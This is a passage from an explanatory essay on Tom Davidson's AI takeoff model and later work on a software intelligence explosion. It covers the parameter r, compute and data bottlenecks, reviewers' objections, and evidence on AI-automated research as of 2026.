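The result is too close to settle whether the model's takeoff is slow. Davidson calculated the median for each date separately, so the three figures can come from different simulations and may not describe any single possible future. The model also leaves out delays in using AI, but adding them wouldn't necessarily make takeoff slower by Christiano's test. If firms take longer to adopt weak AI than strong AI, the delays would reduce early growth most and make the later acceleration sharper.

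A simplified version of the model shows why growth accelerates so much. In it, buildings, machines and other capital account for half of output, and cognitive work accounts for the rest. AI's contribution to economic growth is half the growth rate of effective compute, multiplied by the share of cognitive tasks AI performs. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, AI adds 5 percentage points to growth when it does 10% of tasks and 40 points when it does 80%. Moving quickly from 10% to 80% could shorten the doubling time of world output from about twenty years to about two.

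Davidson expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition, followed by ratios slightly below 2. He gives more than a 20% chance that some ratio will exceed 8, but thinks it plausible that every ratio will stay below 2.

Economic growth may be the wrong thing to watch, because Davidson warns that signs of AI in the economy could appear long after dangerous abilities do. He notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's blog post, has criticised measures based on output for similar reasons. Equipment shortages can also make output misleading. In the model, going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might increase output by much less than a factor of two.

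### Reviewers who expected faster or slower progress

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares gave Davidson feedback on the report. Davidson credits Christiano with the objection that much past software progress may have come from adapting algorithms to larger computers. If so, better algorithms would be harder to find once the supply of computing power stopped growing.

Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman commissioned a test of this objection using a 1998 chess program, Fritz, and a 2021 program, Stockfish. If modern algorithms depend on modern hardware, Stockfish's advantage should be larger when both programs have more computing power. Its advantage in chess rating was slightly smaller at the newer level of computing power, about 800 points compared with 1,000 at the older level. But its advantage in efficiency was larger, since it needed about a five-hundredth of the computation to match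 Fritz at the newer level, compared with a hundredth at the older one. Davidson concluded that software progress plausibly depends on larger hardware to some extent. He lowered his probability of a "software-only singularity", in which software progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, from about 70% to about 65%.

Schneider-Joseph raised the related problem that multiplying hardware by software treats a better algorithm as equally valuable at every scale. He cited measurements comparing transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. If that pattern continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, Davidson's method would underestimate the improvement by a factor of about 150. Three such advances would increase the error to a factor of several million.

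Schneider-Joseph thought there was a good chance that takeoff would come much sooner and go much faster than Davidson predicted. He said he wouldn't be shocked if a new trick, such as a better way of having models write out their reasoning, took AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. Davidson's model can't represent such tricks well, because it treats better algorithms as a steady saving in computation. Schneider-Joseph was right about this weakness, since reasoning did turn out to be important, but reasoning hasn't yet taken AI straight to full automation.

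If something like Davidson's model is correct, however, Schneider-Joseph expects a slower takeoff than Davidson does. He objects to how Davidson combines evidence about the effective FLOP gap. The gap should run from the easiest economically useful task for AI to the hardest. Brain sizes and scores on language tests each cover only part of that range, so they give only minimums for the gap. He argues that averaging several minimums makes little sense and that Davidson should give most weight to the largest. This seems right to me, and it would mean that Davidson's best guess for the gap, four orders of magnitude, is too low.

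He also questions how the model handles delays. Davidson partly accounts for the work of adopting AI by assuming a smaller gap, which shortens takeoff. Schneider-Joseph points out that progress can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks toward zero. A smaller gap doesn't capture this, so he wants Davidson to either model the delays directly or explain why they would disappear.

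Schneider-Joseph also suggested testing the model against history by starting it in 2012 and comparing its forecasts with what happened over the following decade. He admitted that this would be a weak test, because Davidson had probably chosen some of the inputs with that decade in mind. Davidson responded by listing validation among the report's open questions, with a link to Schneider-Joseph's suggestions. He also adopted Schneider-Joseph's proposal to explain the gap using the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide that floods the low ground first.

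Trent Kannegieter thought Davidson's dates were too early. In December 2023, he published a review with five independent arguments for later median dates, and he says Davidson encouraged him to share it.

In a June 2023 essay, Scott Alexander described the report as a more detailed version of the gradualist side of the dispute, and he noted that it models only the current approach to AI. People who expect a new approach to make these calculations irrelevant therefore have little reason to accept its conclusions. Changing the model's inputs easily moved the date of AGI, but Alexander found it harder to remove the burst of progress around that date. Asked why growth levels off afterwards, Davidson said that hardware and software approach fundamental limits, and that he had left out how AI could design better robots, which would then build more robots and chips.

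### The argument of December 2025

The report came up again in an argument about whether Open Philanthropy, its publisher, had taken AI seriously early enough. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement of letting bad forecasts determine their funding. His examples were Cotra's 2020 estimate that AGI was about thirty years away and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

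Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people who expected AGI sooner, or thought catastrophe more likely, had controlled substantial funding or received Open Philanthropy's public backing. He would count only opinions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He argued that ChatGPT had changed which opinions were respectable, so later views couldn't show how Open Philanthropy had reasoned when holding them damaged people's social standing.

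Comments on 21 and 22 December cited Davidson's work, which gave a median date of 2043 for full automation. Although Davidson released his draft after ChatGPT, someone who had worked on the engineering of the model said that he had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. By this account, he spent the next year adding features, responding to feedback and checking the results, and had essentially finished the report before ChatGPT came out. The report gives the largest training run "as of July 2022", which offers some support for this.

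This is good evidence that Davidson didn't form his view in response to ChatGPT, but it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's standard. He had said in advance that he wouldn't count Open Philanthropy's tolerance of disagreement among its staff. An unpublished draft shows that someone there was working on a faster forecast, but not that the forecast influenced grants or that the organisation publicly supported it before November 2022. Other commenters addressed funding directly and said that many grants had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines or higher risk.

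In the same discussion, Yudkowsky called estimates based on biological comparisons "facially absurd". That criticism also applies to Davidson's model, which takes its most influential input, the AGI training requirement, from Cotra. Rejecting Cotra's estimates therefore means rejecting the three-year median as well as the date.

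## The work on a software intelligence explosion, 2023 to 2026

Davidson's 2023 model is mostly about the years before AGI. He estimated, almost as an aside, that superintelligence would follow within a year, based on a quick calculation of how much research AGI could do. Much of his later work is about the period between AGI and superintelligence, and about whether the "software-only singularity" of the 2023 report could happen on a fixed stock of chips. He and his co-authors now call it a "software intelligence explosion".

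In his September 2023 talk to staff, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. In his example, the chips that trained an AGI could run it 40 million times a second, with each run producing roughly a word. Even if AGI needed a thousand runs to match one second of human thought, it would add the equivalent of about 40,000 people's research labour, whereas AI companies in 2023 had a few hundred people working on their best systems.

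Davidson thought this might make software progress ten times faster. Training could then become about ten thousand times as efficient in one year, which he compared to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4. The starting point, though, would be a system that could already do the work of the best researchers.

Whether such a pace could last depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Davidson imagined one AGI that writes three research papers in three months, after which the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two AGIs finish in two months and progress speeds up, which he called "Foom". If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows down, which he called "Fizzle". Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about "foom" in 2008, but Davidson's version requires only ordinary improvements that come at slightly shorter intervals, rather than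 a single great leap.

### What r measures

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce the question to one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. They count an improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

Each doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But AI is now doing the research, and each doubling effectively doubles the amount of AI, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. When r is above 1, that factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

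| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 2 months | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 days | 6.3 months |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinite progress after about nine months, but in reality r would fall as software approached physical limits. The formula matches two examples that Eth and Davidson work through. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and at r = 3, each takes 63% as long as the last.

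The table exaggerates the effect of r, because it assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate one another's work and have to share the same chips. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden allow for this in a later paper by multiplying the exponent by a number p, with a median of 0.3. Each doubling then takes about 5% longer than the last at r = 0.8 and about 3% less time at r = 1.2. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but a value slightly above 1 no longer produces an explosion within months.

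Progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles out. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware combined.

Because r applies to human researchers too, Eth and Davidson could estimate it from existing records. Epoch AI had compared the efficiency of image-recognition programs with the number of people publishing in the field, and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised these figures to allow for gains in ability and for improvements made after a model's initial training, and their best guess was between 1 and 4. None of these estimates is based on language models,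 and counting authors is a crude way to measure research.

### How much progress fits into a year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of the explosion. Their simulation starts when AI fully automates AI research, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant and draw each input at random from a range.

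| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour because experiments still need chips. Five AI researchers who answered a survey estimated overall speed-ups of 2 to 20 times, which imply about a tenfold speed-up in software alone. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

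For r, they started from Epoch AI's 1.4 and doubled it, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI. They raised the result to 4 to account for improvements made after training. Then they cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because some algorithms work only on ever-larger hardware, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps give about 0.6. Whether progress accelerates at all in the median case therefore depends on the doubling, and their only evidence for it was small experiments and studies of human productivity.

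The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, against about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a ten-thousandfold improvement. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude beyond that, because humans see little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant things, and have brains limited by the size of the skull. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit.

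They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Software accounts for half of recent progress in the model, so getting three years of total progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Ten years of progress in one requires a twentyfold speed-up. The range for the initial speed-up alone gives a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold and a 17% chance that it is at least twentyfold, so the one-year results would hardly change if progress then stayed at a constant speed. Acceleration matters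 more over shorter periods. The simulations give a 41% chance of three years' progress in four months and a 12% chance of ten years' progress, while a constant speed would give about 21% and zero.

### Warning and rivals in a continuous explosion

Nothing in this work requires AI to jump to a new level of ability, and Eth and Davidson say so. In their mechanism, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which resembles what Christiano described in 2021. But the pace is closer to what Yudkowsky feared. Davidson and Houlden still call their forecast more conservative than Bostrom's, because he thought the transition could plausibly take only days or weeks. They expect that progress thirty times as fast for a year would require a major new paradigm, which their model leaves out.

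Christiano expects that a slightly weaker system will always come before a more powerful one, and that somebody else will probably have such a system. The first claim still holds in a software intelligence explosion, but the weaker system may be only a few weeks older, and the company that built it may never have released it.

Rivals are less help because automating research can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one company is six months behind when another automates its research. At the median initial speed-up, the leader then makes about four years' worth of progress a year. By the time the follower reaches the point where the leader automated its research, the leader is two years of ordinary progress ahead, though the delay is still six months. The follower's own AI could shorten that delay. Davidson told Anthropic that companies can estimate how many chips their rivals have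 but can't easily see their software progress. He worried that a careful company might rush because it suspected a competitor was about to pull away.

People inside the companies could still have plenty of warning. Davidson expected AI research to speed up gradually, and he proposed that developers without protections in place pause if three years' worth of software progress took less than 18 months. He added a second trigger, AI that can complete a wide range of hard research tasks by itself, in case a new model made the acceleration sudden. A gradual start gives people time to notice, but it doesn't slow the later stages. When Davidson and Houlden simulated a version in which AI's contribution grows over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because they had also chosen more generous inputs for that version.

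The wider economy may provide much less warning. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson expects the explosion to happen inside a data centre, with AI trained mainly to do AI research. The AI would learn most other jobs afterwards, within about a year in competitive industries. Christiano, by contrast, expected weaker AI to transform the world first. Davidson's scenario allows for valuable AI before the explosion, but much of the transformation comes after AI has become superhuman at research.

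### Chips, data and the value of r

Davidson told Anthropic that the best objection to a software intelligence explosion was that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI later quantified this objection using ρ, the substitution parameter from Davidson's 2023 model. If labour and computing power count equally, unlimited labour can speed up research by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). Estimates for American manufacturing put ρ at about −0.4. At that value, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make progress only about six times as fast.

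Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this extrapolates much too far from the manufacturing data. Those studies cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

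A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. Davidson points out that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. That is a good reply to the strictest version of the objection. His argument that a maximum speed-up below ten is implausible is based on conversations with AI researchers and his own judgement.

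Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would let the explosion get well under way before a limited supply of chips slowed it. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. His papers with Eth and Houlden set ρ at 0, which he admits is probably a bit too high.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power at AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model the two are good substitutes. But when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the same data implied that extra labour was almost useless without extra chips. The answer depends on which experiments researchers need, and the available data isn't enough to determine that. A summary of the forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*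 gives a less favourable estimate, in which chip shortages cut r about threefold, to below 1. The post proposes testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

Davidson's September 2026 paper examines how much problems with training data would slow the explosion. AI companies currently improve their data by paying experts and copying tasks from real software, but AI that is better than any expert will have to create better material itself. It will also have to learn newly invented techniques that no textbook explains, and today's AI needs many examples to learn anything well. Davidson argues that these problems make every step harder by about the same amount. If every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

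He is more worried about algorithms that work only in larger training runs. If progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve, which he says "could very plausibly block" the explosion. But Davidson and Houlden had already cut r by nearly half for much the same reason, so halving their estimate of 1.2 would count some of the effect twice.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, questions whether a single r is enough. A single r implies that enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per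 chip on those tasks. An explosion needs the returns to both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, humans remain the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete half the time. The evaluation group METR finds that this length has doubled every four to seven months. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The ranges around both estimates extend well below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. His model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training could still prevent an explosion.

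The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but occurs in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest. Christiano proposed tracking almost exactly this rate in 2021, over Yudkowsky's doubts. If Tadepalli's model is roughly right, it was the most useful thing to measure.

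### What AI could do by late 2026

AI companies have already automated part of the loop. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one model carried out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had yet achieved full self-improvement, in which AI designs its successor without human help.

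Inventing methods has proved harder for AI than refining them. In a test by the AI company Prime Intellect, models tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 and closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. Two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* offer early evidence that AI is worse at open-ended research than at narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

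These results suggest that AI couldn't yet replace every human researcher, the point at which Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins. They give little indication of how soon it will be able to, and they don't rule out an abrupt acceleration. If invention is the last part of research that needs people, it could limit the pace of research until AI can do it. Research could then speed up sharply, even if AI had been getting steadily better at inventing.
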